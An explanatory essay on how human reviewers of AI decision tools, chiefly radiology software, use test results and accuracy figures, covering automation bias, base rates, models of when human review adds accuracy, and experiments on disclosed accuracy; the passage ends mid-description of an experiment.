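# What a Human Reviewer Needs to Know About an AI's Tested Competence

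## What separates substantive review from ceremonial review

Hospitals, employers, banks and police forces have people review an AI system's output before it takes effect, as a safeguard against the system's mistakes. This does little good if the reviewer cannot tell when the system is likely to be wrong, and much of what anyone can know about that in advance comes from tests. Some test results help reviewers catch errors, while others only change how often reviewers agree with the AI.

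Suppose a radiologist opens the head CT of a patient with a sudden, severe headache. An AI tool has already analysed the images and found no bleeding in the brain, and the radiologist must approve or reject that reading. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of tool as its worked example. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and a clinician decides. Newer products also draft the report. In June, Aidoc (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted Breakthrough Device Designation to First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text. The radiologist keeps final approval (Hall, 2026).

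The radiologist is the reviewer, or overseer. Rejecting the AI's reading is an override, and following it is reliance. Following a wrong reading is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that other factors also influence. For example, a radiologist may distrust the tool and still approve its reading because forty scans are waiting. Trust calibration is the match between how far she trusts the tool and how well it performs.

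Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the bias is much older than current AI and well documented in aviation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), also describes it in radiology, citing an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested category beside each one. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of both experienced and novice readers dropped significantly, even though the evidence against it was in the image they were reading.

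Discrimination is a reviewer's ability to tell the AI's right outputs from its wrong ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) takes the idea from signal detection theory, which distinguishes sensitivity, how well a person detects errors, from response bias, how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence. A simple count of overrides does not separate the two.

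Two reviewers can override an AI tool equally often and get very different results. Suppose the tool gives a yes-or-no reading on each of 100 scans and gets 90 right, and two radiologists each override 10 readings. One corrects eight wrong readings and mistakenly reverses two right ones, which reduces the errors from 10 to 4. Her colleague overrides at random, so on average he corrects one error and creates nine, which leaves 18. If the hospital then warns both of them that the tool is worse than they thought, the colleague may override 20 readings instead of 10, which would leave 26 errors on average.

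Review is substantive when it changes wrong outputs more often than it spoils right ones. Ceremonial review has little or no chance of correcting an error, and the usual example is a reviewer who approves everything. A reviewer who overrides outputs at random is worse, because patients would be better off without his review.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

What does a person need in order to review substantively? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, answer from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. On their account a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

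- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is there and what would avert it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due.

Because of the "if and only if", one missing condition is enough to defeat the review, although all four come in degrees and the amount needed varies with the setting. Sterz and colleagues also argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. It follows that a radiologist who had no way of knowing that a reading was wrong is not morally responsible for letting it through, even with her signature on the report. (They warn against carrying this over into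 law, where definitions of responsibility differ.)

Test results bear mainly on epistemic access. The radiologist already knows what a haemorrhage looks like, what the patient complained of, and what happens if treatment comes late. She can learn from a test, but not from her training, how often this particular tool errs on scans blurred by the patient's movement. Sterz and colleagues match the epistemic access condition to the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to understand a high-risk system's capacities and limitations.

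The definition requires only "sufficient" knowledge. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness as deliberate, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different knowledge. That seems fair for a definition, but it does not tell a hospital which facts to give its radiologists. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring also requires that the right information be available to the overseer, and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. A failure rate in a procurement file does not meet even the first of these requirements, although someone at the hospital has it.

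Review can also fail because reviewers lack the power to act on what they know. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Better figures on the algorithm's accuracy would not have changed that. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. A "reject" button would also be a pseudo-option if the reading went to the ward anyway.

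Self-control fails in more ordinary ways, through exhaustion or boredom. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Competing tasks have a similar effect. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who only watched the automation caught almost all of its failures, while people who also had other tasks tended to miss failures when the automation was highly reliable. Researchers repeated the multitasking experiment with experienced pilots and got the same result.

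Reviewers' intentions are harder to observe, and employers can influence them without meaning to. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. Sterz and colleagues add the example of a reviewer who lets a doubtful output stand because every override requires a report. They also worry about people with two roles, such as a hiring manager who has to find the best candidates and watch for unfairness in the AI that ranks them. The CT radiologist also has two roles, since she uses the tool to get through her list and is supposed to check it.

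A human check may add little when the reviewer lacks knowledge or good intentions. In an experiment described by the EU Policy Lab (2025), human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. The result alone doesn't show whether they failed to notice the discrimination or did not mind it. In interviews, though, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which a test report would do little to change.

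The conditions are not fully separate. Sterz and colleagues observe that automation bias is most likely with a system that performs well, because it is then rational for reviewers to turn their attention elsewhere. So a good test result, which falls under the knowledge condition, can reduce a reviewer's attention and eventually their willingness to check. Their paper is conceptual, and they say that working out which practical factors help or hinder each condition will take a lot of empirical research.

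### Why trust has to vary with the case

A radiologist who has the power, attention and will to review the tool's output still needs to know how far to trust it. Lee and See's review gives reasons to think that the tool's test score is too coarse a guide.

They want trust to match capability. Too much trust leads people to rely on automation when they should not, and too little leads them to reject help they could have used. They add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability; it is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether a person's trust fits the particular function and the current circumstances. A radiologist with high functional specificity trusts the tool's bleed detection and its fracture detection separately, each on its own record. With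 high temporal specificity, she also adjusts her trust as circumstances change instead of relying only on the long-run average.

The tool that is right on 90 scans in 100 could be right on 95% of the 80 that are sharp and only 70% of the 20 that are blurred. (These numbers are also invented.) A radiologist who trusts the tool at 90% on every scan trusts it too little on the sharp scans and too much on the blurred ones. The 90% figure gives her no reason to look harder at one scan than at another. If she knows that six of the ten errors are among the blurred scans, she can spend more time on those, because she can see the blur herself.

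The evidence Lee and See collected suggests that people can adjust their trust to the situation and to individual parts of a system. Air traffic controllers trusted their decision aids more appropriately after training on how the aids' reliability varied with the situation. People kept using faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand, and a small unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large constant one. In simulated process control, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones.

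Most of these people could watch the machine fail, and even they learned with a delay. In one set of experiments, a fault had its largest effect on trust immediately, and the remaining effect decayed exponentially. A model of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how operators relied on the automation. Radiologists often can't see the failure at all. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) has warned the FDA that failures in radiology AI may be silent, appearing as a missed finding or a late diagnosis with no visible malfunction. In April 2026 the FDA denied a petition to exempt some radiology software from review before sale, rejecting the petitioner's claim that radiologists readily detect changes in such software by looking at the images. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency replied that a physician reading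 a screening mammogram often cannot tell the software's true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. When reviewers learn this slowly from experience, they have to rely more on what they learned beforehand.

Lee and See advise designers to show the automation's past performance and how that performance depends on the situation. They also caution that making information available does not ensure appropriate trust, because people have to be able to understand it.

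### What a reviewer could be told

A hospital that wanted to follow this advice could choose from at least six kinds of fact. The examples describe the same imaginary CT tool.

| Kind of fact | What the radiologist might read |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | The tool was right on 90% of test scans. |
| Accuracy by type of case | It was right on 95% of sharp scans and 70% of blurred ones. |
| Confidence on this case | The estimated chance that this reading is right is 65%. |
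| Accuracy compared with the reviewer's own | On the same blurred scans, you were right 85% of the time. |
| Test conditions and date | The test used 2,000 scans from two hospitals, in March 2025. |
| Who did the testing | The manufacturer ran the test; no outside group has repeated it. |

Overall accuracy is the simplest to state, though turning it into the chance that a particular output is wrong takes some arithmetic. Reviewers can easily overlook how the tool's record compares with their own. If a tool is right 70% of the time, a reviewer who would be right 60% of the time should defer to it, but one who would be right 85% of the time should be suspicious of it. People are poor judges of which kind of reviewer they are. Lee and See cite a study in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic aid, even though the aid's performance was modelled on their own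 behaviour and was exactly as good.

Test conditions and the identity of the tester affect how far a reviewer can trust the other figures, though they give no direct information about the scan on the screen. A *PLOS Digital Health* report, covered by the radiology news site AuntMinnie in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, found that 3 of 1,059 cleared radiology AI devices had registered prospective trials, which enrol patients and then follow what happens to them. Manufacturers' own testing has also been uneven. Carey reports that the FDA reviewed several years of clearances for one category of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software and found that it had put every application on hold at some point, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results. Many of those manufacturers had already obtained clearance for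 a similar product.

A hospital could print any of these facts beside a scan, but a fact improves decisions only if it leads the radiologist to override more of the AI's wrong readings without also overriding more of its right ones. Even an accurate, relevant fact can fail to do this. Finding out which facts help requires an experiment that counts both kinds of override.

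## From a test score to the chance that this output is wrong

The radiologist with the head CT knows that the tool was right on 90% of test scans, and it reads the scan in front of her as "no bleeding". The chance that it missed a haemorrhage depends on how common bleeding is among the patients who get this scan. It could be 10%, as she might infer from the test score, but it could also be 0.1%.

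### How common the illness is

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the AI correctly flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all patients who are ill. A reviewer can use these three numbers to calculate the two she needs: the false discovery rate, which is the share of the AI's positive findings that are wrong, and the false omission rate, which is the share of its negative findings that are wrong.

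Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so its accuracy is 90% regardless of how many patients are ill. If 1% of 10,000 patients are ill, the tool flags 90 of the 100 ill patients and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Of its 1,080 positive findings, 990 (about 92%) are wrong. Of its 8,920 negative findings, only 10 (0.11%) are wrong. If half of the 10,000 patients are ill, the tool produces 5,000 findings of each kind, and 500 of each (10%) are wrong.

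| Patients who are ill | Accuracy | Positive findings that are wrong | Negative findings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 92% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 35% | 90% | 17% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

Published test results often come from the bottom of this table. According to *ESR Essentials*, a guide for European radiologists (Klontzas, Groot Lipman et al., 2025), in studies submitted for regulatory approval it is common for about half of the patients to have the disease, mainly because a lower share would require a much larger sample. A hospital that copied the false discovery rate from such a study could expect 10% of its alarms to be false when 92% would be. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better, but only if the hospital's ill patients are about as easy to spot as those in the test.

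The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* estimates that 40–50% of AI alerts for brain bleeds are false among unselected emergency patients, and that fewer than 2% of the scans the AI clears in a typical emergency department contain a bleed. The radiologist's patient has a sudden, severe headache, which is itself a reason to suspect bleeding. Bleeds are more common among such patients than among emergency patients in general, so a "no bleeding" result is more likely to be wrong.

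A reviewer can also raise accuracy by reviewing badly. Among 10,000 patients with a base rate of 1%, a reviewer who rejected every positive finding would raise accuracy from 90% to 99%, because she would correct 990 false alarms and reject only 90 correct findings. But she would also send home all 100 ill patients. When a miss does more harm than a false alarm, accuracy is the wrong measure because it counts both errors equally.

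Real screening data are about as lopsided as the 1% example. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran the open-source model Mirai on 114,229 screening mammograms, 0.76% of them from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. They simulated a workflow in which the AI rules out low-scoring mammograms and radiologists read the rest. At a cut-off score of 0.20, sensitivity was 74% and specificity 75%. Of the 85,220 mammograms ruled out, 223 (0.26%) were cancers. Of the 29,009 left for radiologists to read, 97.8% were not cancers. A radiologist who knew only that the model was 75% accurate would badly misjudge its chance of being wrong in both groups.

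Even 97.8% is an average over every score above the cut-off. By the paper's counts, only 9 of the 1,321 mammograms that scored between 0.20 and 0.21 were cancers, or 0.7%, which is no higher than the share in the whole sample. Among mammograms that scored above 0.40, 4% were cancers.

Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, propose showing radiologists the false discovery and false omission rates that result from using each score as a cut-off. They want hospitals to calculate these rates from their own past cases, because a manufacturer's test population may differ. They expect the rates to make radiologists more consistent and reduce their false alarms, and they outline an experiment in which the same radiologists would read the same images with and without the rates, about a month apart. The proposal was untested when they published it. The rates would correct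 a badly wrong impression of what a score means, but they would not show which flagged cases are real, so a radiologist who learns that 98% of flagged mammograms are false alarms would still have to identify the 2% that are not.

### When review beats the AI alone

Whether a reviewer corrects more errors than she creates depends on her own skill as well as the AI's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a simple model for two-way decisions such as "bleeding" or "no bleeding". The reviewer forms her own judgment and then sees the AI's. If they agree, she keeps it. If they disagree, she follows the AI or rejects it. The model has four quantities:

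- p_H is the probability that the reviewer is right on her own.
- p_AI is the probability that the AI is right.
- HR, the hit rate, is how often she follows the AI when it disagrees with her and is right.
- FAR, the false alarm rate, is how often she follows the AI when it disagrees with her and is wrong. (It has nothing to do with the AI's own false alarms.)

The model also assumes independent errors, meaning that she is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the AI gets wrong than on any others. The accuracy of the two together is then:

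p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × HR

In the first term both are right. In the second she is right and rejects wrong advice, and in the third she is wrong and follows right advice. Without a reviewer, accuracy would be p_AI. Subtracting that from the sum shows that review adds accuracy only if:

p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − FAR) > (1 − p_H) × p_AI × (1 − HR)

The left side is what she gains by rejecting wrong advice, and the right side is what she loses by rejecting right advice.

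Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time when working alone. When she disagrees with an AI, she follows its advice 80% of the time if it is right and 50% of the time if it is wrong. She reviews 1,000 outputs from an AI that is 90% accurate. Of its 100 errors, she would judge 80 correctly on her own, and she rejects the AI's answer in half of those, which corrects 40 errors. Of its 900 right answers, she disagrees with 180 and rejects a fifth of those, which introduces 36 errors. Her review raises accuracy from 90% to 90.4%.

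If the AI is instead 97% accurate, it makes only 30 errors in 1,000 answers, and she corrects 12 of them. She also changes about 39 of the 970 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 97% to about 94.3%, although she is as skilled as before. That is still much better than the 80% she would manage alone.

In terms of odds, the condition is that she must be more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice, by a factor greater than the AI's odds of being right divided by her own. She rejects 50% of wrong advice and 20% of right advice, which is a factor of 2.5. Her odds of being right are 4 to 1. The 90% accurate AI's odds are 9 to 1, so she needs a factor above 2.25 and meets the condition. The 97% accurate AI's odds are about 32 to 1, so she would need a factor of about 8. At her current rejection rates, she stops being useful once the AI is more than 90.9% accurate.

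Telling her that the AI is 97% accurate could stop her from doing harm, because she could respond by overriding it less, but it gives her no new way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Under the standard signal detection model, which Berger and colleagues also use, the best she could do with her present ability to tell them apart is to almost never override the 97% AI, and accuracy would be 97.0%. With the 90% AI, the best possible accuracy is about 90.9%. Larger gains require knowledge that helps her tell which outputs are wrong, such as the fact that the tool fails on blurred scans.

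Real reviewers often do worse than this invented one. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were deceptive with the help of a model that was 90% accurate, but their own accuracy was 76%.

Berger and colleagues measured the same quantities in ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying lesions in colonoscopy videos, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases the AI was right and the person's own judgment was wrong, and people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In 13% the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people rejected its answer 80% of the time. Compared with always following the AI, people gained about 10 percentage points by rejecting wrong advice and lost about 14 by rejecting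 right advice. These are averages over very different tasks, and in some of the datasets people with advice did beat the AI. On the whole, people stuck to their first judgment whether the AI was right or wrong. They also rejected 66% of the right advice that contradicted their judgment, so the 80% is weaker evidence that they could spot the AI's errors.

### When the reviewer and the AI make the same mistakes

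So far the reviewer's errors have been independent of the AI's. That is optimistic, because a scan too blurred for the tool may be too blurred for her. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the probability that both are wrong as:

e_H × e_AI + ρ × √(e_H × (1 − e_H) × e_AI × (1 − e_AI))

Here e_H and e_AI are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are independent. For the reviewer who errs 20% of the time and the AI that errs 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.3 means that both are wrong on 56 cases in 1,000 instead of 20. On her own, she now judges correctly only 44 of the 100 cases the AI gets wrong, down from 80. She also disagrees with fewer of its right answers, 144 instead of 180, but that drop is proportionally smaller. If she follows and rejects advice at the same rates as before, she corrects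 22 errors and creates about 29, and accuracy drops to 89.3%. A correlation of 0.11 is enough to cancel her original gain.

The mammogram data contain this pattern. Radiologists reading without AI had missed 82 of the 223 cancers (37%) that Mirai would have ruled out, but only 66 of the 641 (10%) that it would have retained. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that language models' errors also correlate positively with people's, quite strongly in forecasting. Prompting the models to correct for human errors, argue against the human view or use different information did not reliably produce errors that offset the human ones.

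Overlap does further harm if the reviewer does not notice it. Suppose the radiologist suspects a bleed because of one bright region, and the tool flags the scan because of the same region. If she counts the flag as independent evidence, she becomes too confident. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake. In the model, a person who gives the AI's evidence full weight and ignores the overlap can be less accurate than she would be alone, if she already has more than half of the AI's evidence and the AI is weak enough. In that case, she makes better decisions if she gives the AI less weight than its accuracy warrants.

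Kong and colleagues estimate that the online workers in the data they analyse gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved, which was a bigger problem than ignoring overlap. The workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Those who had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% the model scored alone. Kong and colleagues then simulated a decision rule that used only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question. For GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with the workers' 70%, and raised accuracy to 87.7%. For a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. They attribute this to the workers' ability to read the weaker model's answers and judge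 its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

### Letting the human and the AI judge separately

If people handle AI advice this badly, an organisation could stop giving it to them. Berger and colleagues test a design they call the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person decides, also without AI advice. Because nobody has to estimate how good the AI is or guess when it is wrong, the design is a serious objection to the idea that reviewers need to know an AI's tested competence at all.

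In theory, if errors are independent and the two people are each right 80% of the time, this arrangement reaches 92.8% accuracy with the 90% AI, against 90.4% for the reviewer who sees advice. With the 97% AI it reaches 95.0%, against 94.3%, but that is still worse than the AI alone. The second person accepts right answers 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, and so tells them apart far better than the first reviewer did.

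The design also beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people followed correct AI advice. However, the design requires a second person's time in 20% to 49% of cases.

However, on the cases the AI got wrong, the design was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who had seen the AI's answer as advice. Second judges rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, probably because cases that mislead an AI and one person tend to mislead another person too. The design was still more accurate overall because the AI was right on most cases. It should therefore appeal to an employer that wants higher average accuracy, but less to one that keeps people in the process to catch the AI's mistakes.

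The design also did not reliably improve on the AI. In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied it to six datasets, and it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six. Under the simple model with independent errors, the design beats the AI only if the square of a person's odds of being right exceeds the AI's odds. If people are right 80% of the time, the AI must be right less than about 94% of the time for the design to beat it. Whoever chooses the design therefore needs to know the accuracy of both the AI and the staff, even if the people judging the cases do not.

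Advice shown with the AI's accuracy did better than separate judgment in one task, spotting fake hotel reviews. People were barely better than chance (51%), while the AI was right 87% of the time. The confirmation tree, which uses separate judgments, beat ordinary AI advice by 6.6 points but lost by 6.0 points to advice shown with the AI's accuracy. People who are close to guessing should mostly defer to a good AI, and showing them its accuracy can be enough to persuade them.

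Hospitals may also find it hard to keep the AI's answer from the second judge. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a related workflow on past mammograms from two centres in Britain's National Health Service. A Google AI system replaced the second of two readers, and pairs of human readers settled disagreements between the AI and the first reader. At one centre, the pairs also checked the cases that both the first reader and the AI wanted to recall. The pairs saw the regions the AI had marked, as they would in practice.

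The arbitrators overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 wrong recalls, which spared many healthy women further tests. They also overruled 93 recalls of women who did have cancer, mostly cancers that were in fact found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening round. Before arbitration, the workflow with AI flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%, so most of the AI's advantage in finding these cancers early was lost.

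Some of the 93 rejections were reasonable, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers could check the location. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer, and the arbiters still rejected the recall. Warren and colleagues conclude from the readers' survey answers that training might help readers understand when to trust the tool. They also suggest showing its confidence in each region it marks. An arbiter who can see the AI's answer faces the same question as the radiologist with the head CT.

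## Telling reviewers a single accuracy figure

The simplest fact a hospital could give its radiologist is the tool's overall accuracy. Several research teams have tested the effect of this figure by showing it to some people and withholding it from others. Their participants were mostly online workers judging speed dates, loan applications or photographs of faces. Experts with more at stake may respond differently.

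Much of this work builds on *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), in which 1,994 American workers predicted the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, a worker read about one participant and that participant's impressions of the other person, then predicted whether the participant wanted to meet again. The worker then saw an AI's prediction and could switch to it. One group learned nothing about the AI's accuracy. Each of the other four read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases, and saw a reminder beside every prediction. The AI's 40 predictions were the same in all five groups, so only the stated accuracy could explain a difference in how often the groups followed them.

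Reading that the AI was 90% or 95% accurate made people follow it more often than reading 60%, 70% or no figure, but there was little difference within either group. Stated accuracy explained 3.6% of the variation in how often people's final answers matched the AI's, and 6.1% of the variation in how often people who had first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

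These effects are much smaller than the accuracy figures would justify. According to a later paper's reading of the results, people agreed with the AI about 75% of the time when they were given no accuracy figure and about 80% of the time when they were told it was 90% or 95% accurate. Someone who believed the 95% figure and had no special talent for judging speed dates should have agreed almost every time.

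### When people also see the AI's results

After 20 dates, Yin and colleagues showed everyone their own score and the AI's, which was always 80%. The stated figure mattered much less from then on, explaining 0.7% of the variation in agreement and 1.4% of the variation in switching.

A second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90% when the AI scored either 100% or 55% on the first 20 dates. The stated figure still affected people who had seen the AI score 100%, but it no longer had a detectable effect on those who had seen it score 55%. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used a wider gap between the stated accuracies, 50% and 90%. This time the stated figure also made a difference after a score of 55%, and a higher observed score increased reliance at both stated accuracies.

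In every group of the first experiment, people agreed with the AI more after they saw it score 80%, even if they had read that its accuracy was 95%. This is probably because they compared the AI's score with their own, and only 68 of the 1,994 had done at least as well as the AI. But when an AI with a stated accuracy of 90% scored 55%, even people who had done worse than 55% did not clearly rely on it more. Yin and colleagues suggest having people make some predictions by themselves before they use a model, so that they find out how good they are.

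They also warn that a few cases are a poor guide to an AI's average performance. An AI that is right 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer of its first 20 cases right. A radiologist whose first 20 cases with the tool went that way would see an accuracy of 80% or less, and might dismiss a good tool.

### A figure that made no difference

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, suspected that people underuse accurate AI because they don't fully understand what a percentage means. They had 281 people accept or reject ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Of these, 87 saw only the advice, 92 also read that the AI was 75% accurate, and 102 read that figure along with an analogy saying the AI was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine,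 or the French train timetable.

The figure did not change how often people followed the AI. People's final decisions were right 54% of the time without the figure, 55% with it, and 48% with an analogy. All three groups would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice, which was right in seven of the ten cases.

This is compatible with the speed-dating results, where figures of 60% and 70% also made no clear difference. He and colleagues chose 75% because a figure of 90% or 95% might have persuaded people to follow the AI without much thought. Their sample was also only large enough to detect a moderate effect reliably, so they could have missed a smaller one.

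Their data on mistakes are more revealing than the null result. Across the three groups, about half of the mistakes came from agreeing with wrong advice and half from disagreeing with right advice. Given how often the AI was right, this means people ended up agreeing with nearly 80% of its wrong answers and only about 65% of its right ones. The cases were hard, and in a pilot study, 20 people without advice were right only 43% of the time. People who are wrong more than half the time on a two-way choice will tend to pick the same answer as the AI more often when it is wrong than when it is right, even before they see its advice. Overall, the 281 people needed to accept more of the AI's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, and a figure of 75% did not help them do both.

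He and colleagues think people followed the AI too little because they overestimated their own skill. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how good people thought they were. The researchers also suggest that the analogies reminded people that the AI could fail without reminding them that they could fail too. One participant observed that even weather experts cannot be completely sure. Another usually distrusted forecasts and so distrusted the AI. In a follow-up, 248 people saw all three analogies. Which one they were reading made no difference to their reliance on the AI, although they knew far more about weather forecasts than about French trains. Because everyone saw analogies, the follow-up could not show whether an analogy is better or worse than the percentage alone.

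### True and false figures

If an accuracy figure helped people find errors, a true one should work better than a false one. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) tested both in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*. Each participant judged whether images of faces were real or computer-generated, first 18 without help and then 18 more with an AI's verdict above each one. The AI was right either 60% or 90% of the time. Four groups of 50 people also saw a sentence above each image giving the AI's accuracy as 60% or 90%, which was true for two groups and false for the other two. Another group of 50 used the 90% accurate AI without any figure.

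The first three columns below come from the paper. The last two follow from its averages for accuracy and agreement.

| AI's real accuracy | Accuracy people were told | People's own accuracy | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 59.6% | 63% | 45% |
| 60% | 90% | 60.8% | 67% | 48% |
| 90% | No figure | 63.2% | 64% | 48% |
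| 90% | 60% | 62.4% | 64% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.2% | 67% | 51% |

People who knew their AI was 90% accurate still got only 65% of the images right, though they could have reached about 90% by copying its answers. They were paid the same regardless of their accuracy, so they had little reason to care about it. They also had to mark the parts of each face that supported their decision, which may have encouraged them to form their own view.

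Telling people that an AI was 90% accurate rather than 60% seems to have made them agree with it slightly more, whether its answers were right or wrong. This happened whether or not the higher figure was true. When the AI was actually 60% accurate, agreement rose by about four points on its right answers and three on its wrong ones. People's own accuracy rose slightly despite the false figure, because the AI was still right more often than not.

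All of these differences are small enough to be chance. Individual scores varied by about 12 points around each group's average, so with 50 people in a group, a gap of two or three points means little. Boyd and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons. The figures in the right-hand column are especially imprecise for the 90% accurate AI, because each group saw only about 90 wrong answers from it in total. The much larger gap between 65% and 90% is not in doubt.

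Boyd and colleagues also conclude that people can sense an AI's quality without being given a figure. Participants may have done so, but less than the raw agreement rates suggest. They agreed with the better AI six or seven percentage points more often, whatever they had read about it. Even if they had ignored the AI, they would have agreed more with the better one, because they and the AI would more often both have been right. Participants judged about 56% of images correctly on their own. At that rate, if their errors were independent of the AI's, chance alone would produce a difference of about four points.

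### Why more agreement can mean fewer errors caught

In the speed-dating, loan and face experiments, any percentage people saw was the same whether the AI's answer was right or wrong. It could therefore change their response bias (how readily they accepted the AI's answers), but it could not directly improve their sensitivity (how well they told right answers from wrong ones).

A change in response bias can still be useful. If a figure makes a reviewer follow right and wrong advice more often by the same number of percentage points, accuracy rises as long as the AI is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. The reviewer from the previous section disagreed with a 90% accurate AI on 260 of 1,000 cases, and the AI was right in 180 of them. She followed 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. Suppose that learning the AI's accuracy raises both rates by ten points.

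| | Before she knows the figure | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors she corrects (out of 100) | 40 | 32 |
| Right answers she spoils (out of 900) | 36 | 18 |
| Final accuracy | 90.4% | 91.4% |

The figure has made her decisions more accurate, but she now catches fewer of the AI's mistakes. A bank that wants as many correct loan decisions as possible should be pleased, but a hospital that employs her to catch missed haemorrhages may not be, even though the figure was true and she responded to it sensibly. If a low figure had made her more suspicious, and both rates had fallen by ten points, she would have caught 48 errors and changed 54 right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy would have dropped to 89.4%.

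A rise in agreement is weak evidence that a disclosure works. Yin and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI and how often they switched to its answer, and neither measure separates right advice from wrong. Their experiments show that a high stated accuracy makes people follow an AI more, but not that it makes them better at judging when to follow it.

### What people assume when nobody gives them a figure

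A reviewer who isn't given an accuracy figure still forms an opinion of the AI. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people judge an AI by how often it agrees with them when they feel confident.

These experiments again used speed dates. A pilot study identified 20 dates on which most people made the same prediction with high confidence, although that prediction was sometimes wrong. In the first experiment, 301 people judged these dates with advice from one of three AIs. Each AI was right on 14 of the 20 dates, but one matched the majority's prediction on 40% of them, another on 70% and the third on 100%. Without learning any scores, everyone then judged ten harder dates, on which all three AIs gave identical advice.

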